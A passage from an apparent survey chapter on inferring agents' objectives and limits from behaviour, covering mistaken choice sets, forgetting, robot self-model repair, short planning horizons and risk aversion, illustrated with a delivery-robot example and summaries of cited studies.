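The same thing can happen to someone watching the delivery robot with the incomplete map. Suppose she assumes that the robot always picks its best option, and thinks it is equally likely to want cheap deliveries or to want to avoid ramps. If she assumes that A was among its options, a single trip by B rules out cheap deliveries, and she becomes wrongly certain that the robot wants to avoid ramps. If she assumes that B was the only option, both objectives predict the trip equally well and she stays at 50–50.

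Jonnavittula and Losey proved that this holds generally for agents that choose perfectly. At worst, an observer who overestimates the choice set may become certain of a wrong objective, while one who underestimates it will learn nothing. Jonnavittula and Losey call the first observer "risk-seeking" and the second "risk-averse". These terms describe the observer's confidence compared with that of someone who knows the true set, not the agent's attitude to uncertain outcomes.

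Waiting for people to reveal their whole choice set takes too long, because people who are trying to teach well rarely demonstrate their worst options. With two options and β = 5, the chance of seeing the worse one in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Jonnavittula and Losey instead generate alternatives from each demonstration by adding small errors, using fewer joystick commands, or holding the commands steadier. They assume that the person could have done these things and nothing better.

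In a test of this method, ten people used a two-axis joystick to control an arm with seven joints. Each of the three tasks included a limitation that kept people from demonstrating what they wanted. In the coffee task, for example, moving the arm sideways also tilted the cup. The method estimated people's objectives more accurately than both standard Bayesian inference, which assumes that people can do anything, and a method that only adds small errors. The tasks favoured the method because they limited every participant by design. An observer who underestimates the choices available to a skilled user with good controls discards useful evidence.

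When the modelled agent is a robot, showing people what it can reach is one way to help them judge which options it has.

### Beliefs distorted by forgetting

A robot may observe everything it needs and then forget some of it. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models agents whose limited memory gives them wrong beliefs. The work was meant to help software assistants understand forgetful users, but it was tested only on simulated users.

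The agent keeps a record of its past observations. At each step, every stored sighting of an important object has a probability θ of turning into a blank. The agent applies Bayes' rule to the remaining observations and chooses a nearly optimal action given the resulting belief. At θ = 0.4, a single sighting has about an 8% chance of lasting five steps.

Zhu and colleagues tested the agent in a T-shaped maze, where it had to look at an object in a room at the bottom, then go to the arm at the top that contained the same object. They trained a separate policy for each value of θ. With perfect memory, the agent looked once and went straight to the correct arm. At θ = 0.4, it stayed longer to look at the object more times. At 0.7, it sometimes forgot the object on the way and went back to check. At 1, it skipped the room and guessed, which is sensible for an agent that would forget the object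 immediately. An observer who didn't know about the memory limit might mistake the detours for random errors.

To infer θ from the agent's movements, Zhu and colleagues used a nested particle filter. A particle is one guess, with a weight that shows how well it has done so far. The outer particles are guesses about θ, and each has its own inner particles, which are guesses about what the agent currently remembers. After every move, the filter does the following:

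1. It updates each guessed memory with the latest observation and applies random forgetting at the rate θ.
2. It works out what an agent with that memory would believe.
3. It calculates how likely such an agent was to make the observed move, and multiplies the weight by that probability.
4. It adds up the inner weights for each θ and rescales them, so that values of θ that predicted the move well gain weight.

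The average error in the estimate of θ fell by 90% within 45 steps and was 0.0087 after 100. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the filter's estimate moved between 0.4 and 0.6 before it settled, because the two rates can lead to similar movements. In further tests, Zhu and colleagues found that the filter learned more slowly and less accurately when the agent's actions were very random.

They also built an assistant that used these estimates. It mostly left agents alone if they had good memories, reminded moderately forgetful ones more often, and told those with a θ of 0.9 or more what to do, since they would forget a reminder immediately.

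These results come from favourable conditions, because the filter used the same model of forgetting that generated the behaviour and the true θ was always one of its eleven candidate values. Robots rarely forget at random. A delivery robot might delete every obstacle from its map after ten minutes and then return to a corridor that is still blocked. The framework accepts any memory model that an engineer can simulate, so she could replace the random decay with this rule and infer the time limit instead of θ.

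### Robots that learn and repair their own body model

In the methods described so far, an outside observer infers an agent's beliefs. A robot can also correct its self-model by comparing it with its sensor readings. This work began with robots, so it doesn't need to be adapted from studies of human subjects.

*Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021) describes a robot that learned to predict the space its whole body would occupy from its joint angles alone. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) replaced the five depth cameras of earlier work with one ordinary camera. It recorded 12,000 images while a four-jointed arm moved through its range. A neural network learned to draw the arm's outline for any set of joint angles, and the robot used these drawings to plan movements around obstacles. When the researchers fitted a bent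 link, the drawings no longer matched the camera images. Further training on images of the bent arm reduced the mismatch.

Most methods for noticing a wrong self-model compare the robot's predictions with its observations. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2026) uses this comparison to trigger retraining automatically. The robot predicts its sensor readings and rewards over the next 15 steps, then calculates the average error for each. If either error moves more than three standard deviations from its running average, the robot starts to retrain both its predictive model and its policy. In simulation, Domberg and Schildbach cut the speed of one hind leg of a four-legged robot to a third. The robot stumbled, detected the change and walked steadily again after about four minutes on average, although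 in one run it never recovered.

An alarm of this kind does not identify the fault. Farghdani, Patel and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots*, added a search for the cause on a six-legged robot with one cheap motion sensor. A healthy robot stays nearly level, so the software reports damage if the body rocks by more than 5 degrees within half a second and keeps doing so for 2 seconds. It then uses inverse inference to work out the robot's body from its motion. It represents the body as 18 ones and zeros, one for each leg segment, simulates how various damaged bodies would walk, and adopts the one that best matches the recorded motion as the new self-model.

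The search took about ten minutes and correctly identified the damaged legs in 16 of 18 tests. In both failures the robot had lost one leg, and the search also identified a healthy leg that moves in step with it as damaged. Its count of a leg's missing segments was often wrong, because a stump that doesn't touch the ground hardly affects the body's motion.

A robot can correct its model of its own body faster if it has prepared for damage. In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials*, Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) built a soft robotic wrist that estimates forces from its own deformation. They trained its model on about six hours of recordings from intact, cut and burned parts, and derived a set of typical damage states. After new damage, the wrist finds the mixture of these states that best fits a few seconds of data. This reduced its prediction error by 90% and also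 worked after the researchers glued a part back together. The wrist needs a known force or weight during those seconds to check its estimates against.

Large pre-trained models may be harder to correct. *Pre-trained Image Generators for Adaptive Robot Simulation* (2026) describes a model that predicts images of a robot arm. When the researchers bent the arm by 45 degrees and gave the model an image of the bent arm, it still predicted an intact one. Further training on 300 recorded movements closed only 29% of the gap.

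### Errors that the comparison misses

A robot can notice an error only in something it measures. Domberg and Schildbach also tested a real model car with socks on its rear wheels to make them slip. The car began to spin in corners and its reward fell by about 20%, but its average prediction error barely changed. Its predictions of how fast it was turning had become much worse, and averaging over all its sensors hid this. The car could still detect that something was wrong from the drop in reward.

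A robot's model of its own body can also agree with camera images and still be inaccurate. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, compared two models of a simulated arm that differed only in where they placed the joint axes. The models produced almost equally good images, but the first model's predictions of the arm's tip position were off by 34 mm on average and the second's by 2.5 mm. Both models predicted that the arm would come within about 0.03 mm of its targets, but it missed by an average of 7.6 mm with the first model and 2.3 mm with the second. Chen and Tan conclude that a robot needs an independent measurement of where its arm ends up, for example from an external camera that tracks a marker.

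Sometimes the self-model is right and the error comes from the sensor. In *Robust Visual Embodiment*, Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) found that blurred or noisy images and cluttered backgrounds make visual self-models worse and interfere with recovery from damage. Cleaning up the images and separating the robot from the background restored most of the performance. Other robots in view cause a similar problem. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (2026), a humanoid identifies its own body by finding the one whose movement matches its joint sensor readings.

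That humanoid's self-model covers only the shape of its body, whereas the delivery robot is wrong about its probability of climbing the ramp successfully. A bent arm looks wrong in every picture, but a single climb can't show whether the success rate is 0.8 or 0.9. If the robot starts out considering the two rates equally likely and succeeds on 9 of 10 climbs, the probability it assigns to 0.9 rises only to 59%. With 45 successes in 50 climbs, it reaches 86%. The robot can collect this evidence only by using the ramp, but it will keep taking route B as long as it believes the rate is 0.8 and always follows its plan.

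## Short planning horizons and limited computation

A delivery robot that knows its climbing ability and makes no random errors can still take route B if it doesn't plan far enough ahead. Route A starts with its two high-cost steps, and the delivery that makes up for them comes at the sixth step. A planner that stops at the fifth step counts a cost of 9 for A and 5 for B, with no delivery on either route, so it rates B as better.

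Researchers model short-sightedness with a discount factor, a fixed look-ahead or a limit on computation. The same robot can take different routes depending on which one constrains it, though researchers sometimes treat them as interchangeable.

### Discounting, look-ahead and search budgets

A discount factor γ shrinks rewards and costs by the same proportion for every step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a reward that comes ten steps later counts for about 35% of its full amount. A fixed look-ahead, or planning horizon h, counts everything within h steps in full and ignores the rest. If R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards and costs at each step, the two planners value a route as follows:

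Discounting: E[ R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … ]

Look-ahead: E[ R₁ + R₂ + … + R_h ]

| Limit on the planner | Value of A | Value of B | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| h = 1 | −3 | −1 | B |
| h = 5 | −9 | −5 | B |
| h = 6 | 26 | −6 | A |
| h = 15 | 26 | −15 | A |
| h = 16 or more | 26 | 24 | A |
| γ = 0.9 | 12.8 | 0.1 | A |
| γ = 0.8 | 4.5 | −3.5 | A |
| γ = 0.6 | −2.8 | −2.5 | B |

With a fixed look-ahead, the robot takes B when h is below 6 and A when h is 6 or more. This assumes it must leave its dock. If it could stay there without penalty, a robot with h below 6 would never leave, because it would count only penalties on both routes.

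Between h = 6 and h = 15, the robot takes the better route partly by luck. It counts A's delivery but not B's, so it estimates A's advantage at 32 or more when it is actually 2. If the climb succeeded only half the time, A would be worth 10 per trip, 14 less than B, but the robot would still take it. A robot with h = 5 would take B, so a longer look-ahead doesn't always lead to better choices.

Discounting mostly pushes the robot the other way, towards A. A's delivery comes ten steps before B's, so a moderate discount increases A's advantage, and the robot switches to B only when γ falls below about 0.61. Engineers often convert a discount factor into an "effective horizon" of 1/(1 − γ) steps. By that conversion, γ = 0.8 is a horizon of five steps, yet the robot takes A at γ = 0.8 and B at h = 5. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim,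 Jeong and colleagues, 2026) proves that no discount factor can reproduce a cut-off. Any power of γ stays above zero, whereas a reward beyond the cut-off has a weight of exactly zero.

In some tasks, heavy discounting has much the same effect as a short horizon. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares simulated agents that value information with agents that plan for reward alone. In two tasks that called for several observations before a decision, both kinds of agent behaved identically at a discount factor of γ = 0.9, because discounting made the benefit of later observations too small to affect their choices. At γ = 0.99, the information-seeking agents' success rate was 7 percentage points higher in one task and 22 points higher in the other.

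Discounting can also be part of the objective. If the office values a parcel less the later it arrives, a robot that discounts is doing what its designers want.

A computation budget limits how much work the planner does, so how far ahead it looks depends on the problem. Suppose the delivery robot's planner examines one more step of each route in turn. It needs 12 examinations to reach the sixth step of both routes and find A's delivery. If the building gains a third corridor, a dead end that costs 2 per step, the same 12 examinations reach only the fourth step of each corridor. The robot then goes back to taking B, although neither A nor B has changed. A robot with a fixed look-ahead of six steps would still take A.

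Many planners also add an estimate of the value beyond the point where they stop. With h = 2 and accurate estimates, the delivery robot would value A at −6 + 32 = 26 and B at −2 + 26 = 24, and correctly choose A. A short look-ahead hurts only when the estimate is missing or wrong. If the estimate is exact, the robot behaves the same way at every h, so an observer can't learn h from its choices.

### Inferring a hidden budget

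Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer an agent's goal and its computation budget together. In their example, a maze has a blue star and an orange star. The agent goes to the orange star when the path there is easy to find, but settles for the blue one when that path is just as short but harder to find. No fixed set of rewards would make a perfect planner do this. The Boltzmann rule can't explain it either, because under that rule an action's probability depends on its true value, not on how hard that value is to calculate.

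The method needs an "anytime" planner, which improves its answer in repeated iterations and can give a usable answer after any of them. It then works as follows:

1. The analyst chooses a planner that the agent might plausibly be using, and makes a first guess at the agent's rewards.
2. She runs the planner up to the largest budget she considers possible, and records which actions it would favour after each iteration. Each iteration builds on the one before, so a single run gives her predictions for every smaller budget as well.
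3. She averages these predictions, weighting each by the probability that the agent has that budget: P(action) = sum over b of P(b) × P(action | rewards, b). Here b is the hidden number of iterations, which may change from one decision to the next.
4. A computer adjusts the rewards and the budget probabilities together until the observed actions are as likely as possible. Several agents can share one set of rewards while each has its own budget probabilities.

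MIT News' *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior* describes this as matching the agent's decisions to the algorithm's to find the step where the agent stopped planning.

Suppose each iteration extends the delivery robot's look-ahead by one step, and the analyst considers every budget from 1 to 16 equally likely. She knows the objective and assumes that the robot chooses between its calculated values with β = 0.5. The probability that the robot takes route B is then 0.73 at a budget of 1, 0.88 at budgets of 2 to 5, practically zero at 6 to 15, and 0.27 at 16. After one trip by B, she can be 94% sure that the budget is below 6. The other 6% is the chance that the robot plans to the end and slips, and she needs more than one trip to tell these two causes apart. If she also doubts the objective, she repeats the calculation for each candidate objective and compares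 the totals.

Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents in mazes with five exits. The agents had budgets that let them search 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead, and they used a rough formula to value the positions they reached. The method recovered the five budgets almost perfectly, while a Boltzmann model fitted to the same agents gave them all similar values of β. The budget model predicted 44% of the agents' next moves correctly, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model and 16% for a model with every agent's budget set to 20 steps. But the budget model had an advantage because the researchers had used it to generate the behaviour.

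The other two tests used records of real people, and the gains in prediction were much smaller. In a language game, a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener has to pick it out. The budget here is the number of steps of reasoning about how the other player will interpret the words. The task was to predict which colour the speaker meant in 46,994 rounds of play. With a separate budget fitted for each level of player skill, the budget model was right 84.0% of the time and the Boltzmann model 83.9%. With the rounds grouped by difficulty, the Boltzmann model did better, with 83.5% against 82.7%. A listener model that did no reasoning about the other player scored 83.3%, so this game was a poor test of which account predicts better.

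The third test used human chess games and measured the budget as the number of positions a standard search program examined. Jacob and colleagues grouped players by rating and predicted 44.17% of their moves. The rival model predicted 43.77%. It fitted a parameter that controls how far the search strays from the moves people usually play, and was not a Boltzmann model. A model that copied typical human moves without any search predicted 42.06%.

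The stronger evidence from the human data is the pattern in the inferred budgets. In chess, they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per game. In the colour game, the method inferred that speakers reasoned about their listeners only in the hardest rounds, and that the weakest pairs didn't do so at all. The fitted Boltzmann values showed no clear pattern in that game. The method had no information about when budgets should be larger, which makes it more plausible that they measure something real about how people plan.

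For a robot, an engineer may be able to use the actual planning code in step 1 and would then have to infer only where the planning stops. A robot can also keep track of this stopping point itself, and some self-assessing robots use a score for the quality of their own solver.

### Agents that plan in short bursts

A robot usually plans only part of the way to its goal, moves, and then plans again. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) builds this cycle into the observer's model.

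When the modelled agent reaches the end of its plan, or a state the plan doesn't cover, it draws a random budget, the number of states it will examine. Very small and very large budgets are rare. The agent searches towards its goal, usually examining the most promising state next but sometimes a different one. When the budget runs out, it adopts the path to the last state it selected, carries out that partial plan and searches again.

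The observer infers the goal from the agent's moves with an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search. This is a particle filter, like the one for forgetful agents, but each particle is a guess about both the agent's goal and its current partial plan. After every observed step, the algorithm extends only the plans that have run out and then reweights the particles. It can also drop unlikely particles, bring back a goal that the agent now seems to be approaching, or rework a plan from the point where it departed from the observations.

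The algorithm extends plans only as needed, so it avoids a large calculation at the start. A standard Bayesian method that assumes Boltzmann choice has to solve the whole task for every possible goal before it can interpret any moves. In a puzzle with doors, keys and three gems, this took 55 minutes, compared with 3.3 seconds for the new algorithm.

The puzzle also shows that a failed plan can reveal an agent's goal. Each key opens one door and then disappears. In one example, the agent wants the blue gem and uses its only key on the first door, without collecting the two keys it needs to reach the gem. It can now never get there. An observer who assumes that agents only pursue goals they can achieve would then rule out the blue gem, even though opening the door is evidence that the agent wants it. An observer who allows for short plans can conclude that the agent wanted the blue gem and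 failed to think ahead. Similarly, if a delivery robot drives towards the desk and runs out of charge halfway, its supervisor can still learn something about where it was going.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the algorithm's guesses with those of eight people who watched ten such trajectories, six of which were inefficient or failed. The correlation was 0.89 (1 would be perfect agreement). A Boltzmann method reached only 0.51, even though the researchers gave it the states the agent would visit in advance. When an agent turned back for a key it had missed, the Boltzmann method kept rating the wrong gem as the more likely goal, because it assumes that agents are fairly likely to undo a move by mistake.

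The new algorithm's advantage lay in recognising the goal early. A quarter of the way through the gem trajectories, it ranked the right gem first in 74% of cases, compared with 44% for the Boltzmann method with advance information. Three quarters of the way through, the new algorithm was still at 74%, while the Boltzmann method had reached 80%. In a small taxi task, where the ordinary Boltzmann method could finish its calculations, that method overtook the new algorithm by the three-quarter point, with 92% against 67%. The new algorithm also handled the moves of five real people reasonably well, identifying the goal by the three-quarter point in 79% of gem puzzles and 73% of word puzzles.

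### What people infer from mistaken plans

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) tested more thoroughly whether people interpret mistakes this way. It extended the same model so that the agent can also briefly confuse its goal with a similar one, or carry out an action it didn't plan. Participants watched animations of agents making each kind of mistake. The animations paused at intervals, and participants judged which goals seemed most likely.

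The first experiment used 16 versions of the gem puzzle and the answers of 18 people. In one animation, the agent wants the red gem and wastes its key on the first of two doors. People recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as that door opened, although they could see that the agent would never reach it. The bounded-planning model also inferred the red gem at that point. The Boltzmann model's inference shifted towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key. Across all 16 animations, people's judgements correlated with the full model's at 0.87. For animations in which the agent only took a few false steps, simpler models that included only random action errors did slightly better.

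In the second experiment, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. When it built "paer", people judged that it was trying to spell "pear", and the full model inferred the same goal. The Boltzmann model favoured "reap", because the agent could reach it from "paer" in fewer moves. Overall, the full model's inferences had a correlation of 0.86 with people's judgements.

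The Boltzmann model also matched people well on short-sighted plans in the block task. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that this was because the agent could undo these mistakes in one or two moves, so they looked like ordinary slips. A supervisor watching the delivery robot would also struggle to tell short planning from a slip if the robot took one step towards the wrong corridor and then turned back. She would have better evidence of short planning if it went most of the way there before turning back.

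People were better at inferring the goal than at diagnosing the mistake. They noticed 81% of the mistakes in the gem puzzle and 70% in the block task, but correctly identified an unplanned action only 20% of the time. Participants had a short list of possible goals, which made goal inference easier than it would be in an office, where a visitor who passes a delivery robot usually doesn't know where it might be going.

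### Inferring the horizon when the objective is unknown

An observer who knows neither the objective nor the horizon can often explain the same behaviour by changing either one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) treats the discount factor as the horizon and studies several experts who share a reward but discount it differently. For a common form of inverse reinforcement learning, it shows that an analyst who assumes the wrong discount factors will either find no reward that reproduces the experts' behaviour or find one that may still be wrong. In tests with more than two experts, only a small range of discount factors fitted, so the differences between experts helped to reveal both the discounts and the reward.

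Other methods infer how many steps ahead an agent plans. *Inverse Resource Rational Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Model* (2022) learns a range of planning horizons and cost functions from human driving by solving a separate optimisation problem for each possible horizon.

Kim and colleagues let the planning horizon change with the situation. They used recordings of 52 people crossing simulated roads and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. For each task, they trained policies with four different horizons, using the same inferred reward, and then fitted a network that estimates how likely each horizon is in each situation. The resulting model predicted 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions and 71.8% of the drivers', compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method with no limit on the horizon. A version that kept the mixture of horizons fixed throughout each episode reached 61.7%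 and 67.5%, so letting the horizon vary from moment to moment accounts for 3 to 4 points of the gain.

The inferred depths are harder to interpret. Near other vehicles, the method gave more weight to short look-aheads for pedestrians and to long ones for drivers, but the drivers' shifts were only weakly consistent across repeated training runs. The policies also use a learned estimate of the rewards beyond their look-ahead, so the inferred depth partly reflects how much a policy relies on that estimate. Kim and colleagues therefore call the inferred depth a proxy for foresight and suggest testing it by putting people under time pressure.

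Robots commonly use receding-horizon control, in which the controller plans h steps, carries out the first action and then plans again from the new state. Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, work out what an observer can learn from such a controller when the robot's dynamics are linear and its costs are quadratic. In that case, the action is a fixed multiple of the state plus a constant. With one state variable and one control, two numbers therefore determine the robot's behaviour, so an observer cannot recover three unknown parameters of its objective, however long they watch. With n state variables and m controls, an observer can recover at most m × (n + 1) parameters.

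Jin and colleagues assume that the observer already knows h, which is realistic for an engineer who can read the controller's settings. If h is unknown too, the observer has more to infer from the same behaviour. She may still be able to predict the robot. The researchers proved that all objectives that fit the observed actions also lead to the same action at many new states, such as any on the straight line through two states she has already seen.

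A short planning horizon can make the objective easier to infer if the observer knows the horizon. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated drivers who looked 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead under four different reward functions. Drivers who looked 7 steps ahead behaved much the same under all four. With 3 or 5 steps, some rewards led them to merge between two cars and others to overtake by leaving the road, so an observer could learn more about the reward from their behaviour. The delivery robot is a counterexample, because at any h below 6 it ignores the delivery and takes route B whether the parcel is worth 40 or 400.

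### Searching deeply without using the result

An agent may also look far ahead and then ignore what it finds. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found this in language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The models, which date from 2025 or earlier, played a board game in which the first player to line up four pieces wins. For the 14 models whose complete written reasoning was available, the researchers used another language model to extract every sequence of moves each model considered. The deepest sequence per turn averaged 1.78 moves, counting both players' moves. Earlier research estimated 4 to 6 for human players of the same game.

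Chen and colleagues then asked which parts of this search explained each model's moves. One account used the whole search, including the opponent's replies. The other scored only the position immediately after the model's own move. The short-sighted account predicted moves better for every language model they fitted. When only one account was right, it was the short-sighted one 1,236 times and the full-search one 512 times. Deleting passages from the written reasoning also affected the choice of move mostly when those passages dealt with the first moves. Earlier work on people playing the same game had found that the account with deeper search predicted better.

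An engineer who checks the delivery robot's logs could run into the same problem. If the logs show that the planner followed route A all the way to the desk, she would reasonably conclude that h is at least 6. But if a fault in the code makes the robot compare only the first two steps of each route, it will behave as if h were 2. To test for this, she could make the penalty for A's first two steps smaller than B's and see whether the robot switches routes, then restore the original penalties and raise the value of the parcel. A robot that uses only the first two steps will respond to the first change but not to the second.

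## Risk aversion

A delivery robot with an accurate self-model, a long planning horizon and no random errors may still take route B, because B gives a certain reward of 24, while route A gives +30 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1. A risk-neutral robot compares only the average rewards and takes A, but a risk-averse robot gives up some expected reward to avoid the chance of −10.

An observer who considers only average reward will see a loss of 2 on every trip by B and may report a fault. But the designers may have wanted a cautious robot. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a driverless car does not crash on average. They also reject planning only for the worst case, because such a car would never leave the garage. Designers who choose a level of caution between these extremes are choosing what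 the robot should maximise, and B can be the best route by that standard. But if the designers meant the robot to maximise average reward and it became cautious by accident, B is suboptimal.

Caution makes less sense when the robot repeats the same small gamble many times. Over 100 independent trips, route A earns less in total than route B only if more than 15 climbs fail, which has about a 4% chance of happening. An office that cares about yearly totals therefore has little reason to want a cautious delivery robot, unless a failed climb could do harm not counted in the −10. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder case, in which a rescue robot could get stuck on its planned route, but looking for another would delay help to the victims. The rescue robot cannot make up for one failure with hundreds of later successes.

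### Exponential utility

A common way to model risk aversion is to convert each total reward x into a utility and let the robot maximise average utility. Exponential utility uses this formula:

U(x) = (1 − exp(−λx)) / λ

The risk-aversion coefficient, λ, sets how quickly the utility of extra reward diminishes. As λ approaches 0, U(x) approaches x and the robot becomes risk-neutral. A negative λ makes it risk-seeking. At λ = 0.03, the utilities of 30, −10 and 24 are about 19.8, −11.7 and 17.1. Route A's average utility is then about 16.6, which is less than B's 17.1, so the robot takes B.

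Utilities are hard to interpret, so it helps to convert them back into rewards. The certainty equivalent is the guaranteed reward that the robot would accept in place of the gamble:

CE(A) = −(1/λ) × ln[ 0.9 × exp(−30λ) + 0.1 × exp(10λ) ]

| λ | What A is worth to the robot | Route chosen |
|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | 27.2 | A |
| 0 | 26.0 | A |
| 0.01 | 25.2 | A |
| 0.022 | 24.0 | either |
| 0.03 | 23.0 | B |
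| 0.05 | 20.1 | B |
| 0.1 | 11.5 | B |

Like β, λ depends on the reward scale, so multiplying every reward and cost by 10 lowers the switching point from λ = 0.022 to λ = 0.0022. A robot can also be both risk-averse and noisy. With λ = 0.03 and β = 0.5, it values A at 23.0 and B at 24, and takes B on about 62% of trips, compared with 27% if it were risk-neutral.

According to Akella and colleagues, Howard and Matheson introduced exponential utility to control theory in 1972. For small λ, exponential utility is approximately the average minus λ/2 times the variance. Route A's variance is 144, so under this approximation the switch occurs at λ = 0.028. The exact value under exponential utility is lower because route A's variation comes from a rare, large loss.

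The simpler rule can also make a robot choose the worse controller. Majumdar and Pavone compare two controllers in four equally likely situations. The first has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. A robot that adds the variance to the average cost scores them at 3.75 and 3.44 and picks the second, although its cost is higher in one situation and the same in the others. A robot that uses exponential utility doesn't make this mistake.

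An observer can infer λ from the robot's choices. If she knows that the robot has an accurate self-model and makes no random errors, she can conclude from one trip by B only that λ is at least 0.022. She can narrow the range by changing the gamble. If the robot switches to A when she lowers B's reward to 22, λ must lie between 0.022 and 0.038. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) finds more generally that an agent's attitude to risk can be only partly inferred from its behaviour in a single environment.

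### Conditional value at risk

Exponential utility takes every outcome into account. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average over only the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst case. For route A, when α is at least 0.1:

CVaR(A) = 30 − 4/α

The robot switches from A to B when α falls below two thirds. It values A at 22 when α = 0.5, at 14 when α = 0.25, and at −10 when α is 0.1 or less, because it then considers only failed climbs.

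One advantage of CVaR is that α doesn't depend on the reward scale. CVaR also reflects how bad the bad outcomes are, which a limit on their probability does not. Majumdar and Pavone illustrate this with value at risk, the cut-off where the worst fraction of outcomes begins. One task has possible costs of 1, 2 and 3, and another has possible costs of 1, 1.99 and ten billion. The highest cost has a probability of 0.2 in both. The second task looks better by the cut-off for the worst 30%, because 1.99 is less than 2, but the first is better by CVaR.

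Caution under CVaR closely resembles pessimism. The formula above gives the same value as an ordinary average in which the chance of a failed climb is 0.1/α instead of 0.1. At α = 2/3, that chance is 0.15, so the robot acts as if it climbed successfully 85% of the time. A risk-neutral robot with a wrong self-model also switches routes when it believes its success rate is exactly 85%. Majumdar and Pavone cite a more general theorem, that any risk measure meeting four basic consistency conditions, as CVaR does, equals the average under the worst probabilities in some set. Telling risk aversion from a false self-model therefore takes further tests, such as changing the stakes.

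The resemblance is one reason to build cautious robots, because acting on pessimistic probabilities protects a robot whose own estimates are too optimistic. Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, tested this on a real four-legged robot. They trained walking policies on flat ground in simulation. Each policy maximised average reward but had to keep its CVaR above a limit. They then compared two of these policies with one trained without the limit:

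| Policy | Flat ground, reward per second | Ramp, success rate | Rough grass, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05 (most cautious) | 1.05 | 55% | 85% |
| α = 0.25 | 1.31 | 70% | 60% |
| No CVaR limit | 1.35 | 30% | 55% |

The best level of caution depended on the terrain. All three policies always succeeded on flat ground, where caution only slowed the robot down. On the ramp, the most cautious policy took short steps and failed to climb 30% of the time, while the policy without a limit often lost its balance. On artificial turf with soft cones hidden underneath, the most cautious policy stayed upright most reliably.

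Zeng and Dixit also gave the robot a program that tries the policies in turn and increasingly uses the one that earns the most reward. On flat ground and the ramp, the program settled on the policy with the highest reward within about two minutes. On the grass, it ruled out the most cautious policy, even though the robot fell least often with that policy. An observer who counts only average reward would make the same mistake, and Zeng and Dixit list this as a limitation of the program.

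A robot's caution can also vary during a task. The vehicle in *TravSUITE* (2026) adjusts its CVaR level as it drives, becoming more cautious at high speed and accepting more risk when it makes little progress. An observer who fits one level to a whole drive would get an average that might describe few of the vehicle's decisions.

A robot with a fixed α may still seem to change its preferences. Majumdar and Pavone show that a robot applying CVaR to the total cost of a task can reject a plan at the start but find it acceptable one step later, whatever happens in that step. They recommend applying the risk measure step by step, which removes the inconsistency but makes the result harder to interpret.

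### Prospect theory

Exponential utility and CVaR are mostly used to design cautious agents. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed cumulative prospect theory to describe how people actually choose. It adds a reference point that separates gains from losses, extra weight for losses, and distorted probabilities. Its two main formulas are:

v(x) = x^c for gains, and −k × (−x)^c for losses

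w(p) = p^d / [ p^d + (1 − p)^d ]^(1/d)

Here c makes value grow less than proportionally with the amount, and k is the extra weight on losses. When d is below 1, w(p) overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. These weights replace the true probabilities in the average. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists Tversky and Kahneman's estimates for people: c = 0.88, k = 2.25, and d = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

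With these values, and with the weights rescaled to add up to 1, the delivery robot treats its 10% chance of failure as 19%. Route A is then worth about as much to it as a guaranteed 18, so it takes B. The distorted probabilities alone would lower A's value to 22.3, enough to make the robot take B. The extra weight on losses alone would lower it only to 24.75, and the robot would still take A.

Prospect theory can also explain why the same person avoids some gambles and seeks others, for example by buying both insurance and lottery tickets. An agent with a positive λ never prefers a gamble to a guaranteed reward equal to the gamble's average, but a person who overweights a small chance of a large gain may prefer the gamble.

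### Testing prospect theory on people

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) compares prospect theory with noisy rationality as models of human behaviour. Robots used the models to predict what people would do.

In an online study, 30 people imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would pay a fine for returning the car late. The researchers varied the chance of a red light (5% or 95%), how much participants knew about it, and whether they had a time limit. Most participants stopped in every condition, although accelerating had the higher expected reward when the chance of a red light was 5%.

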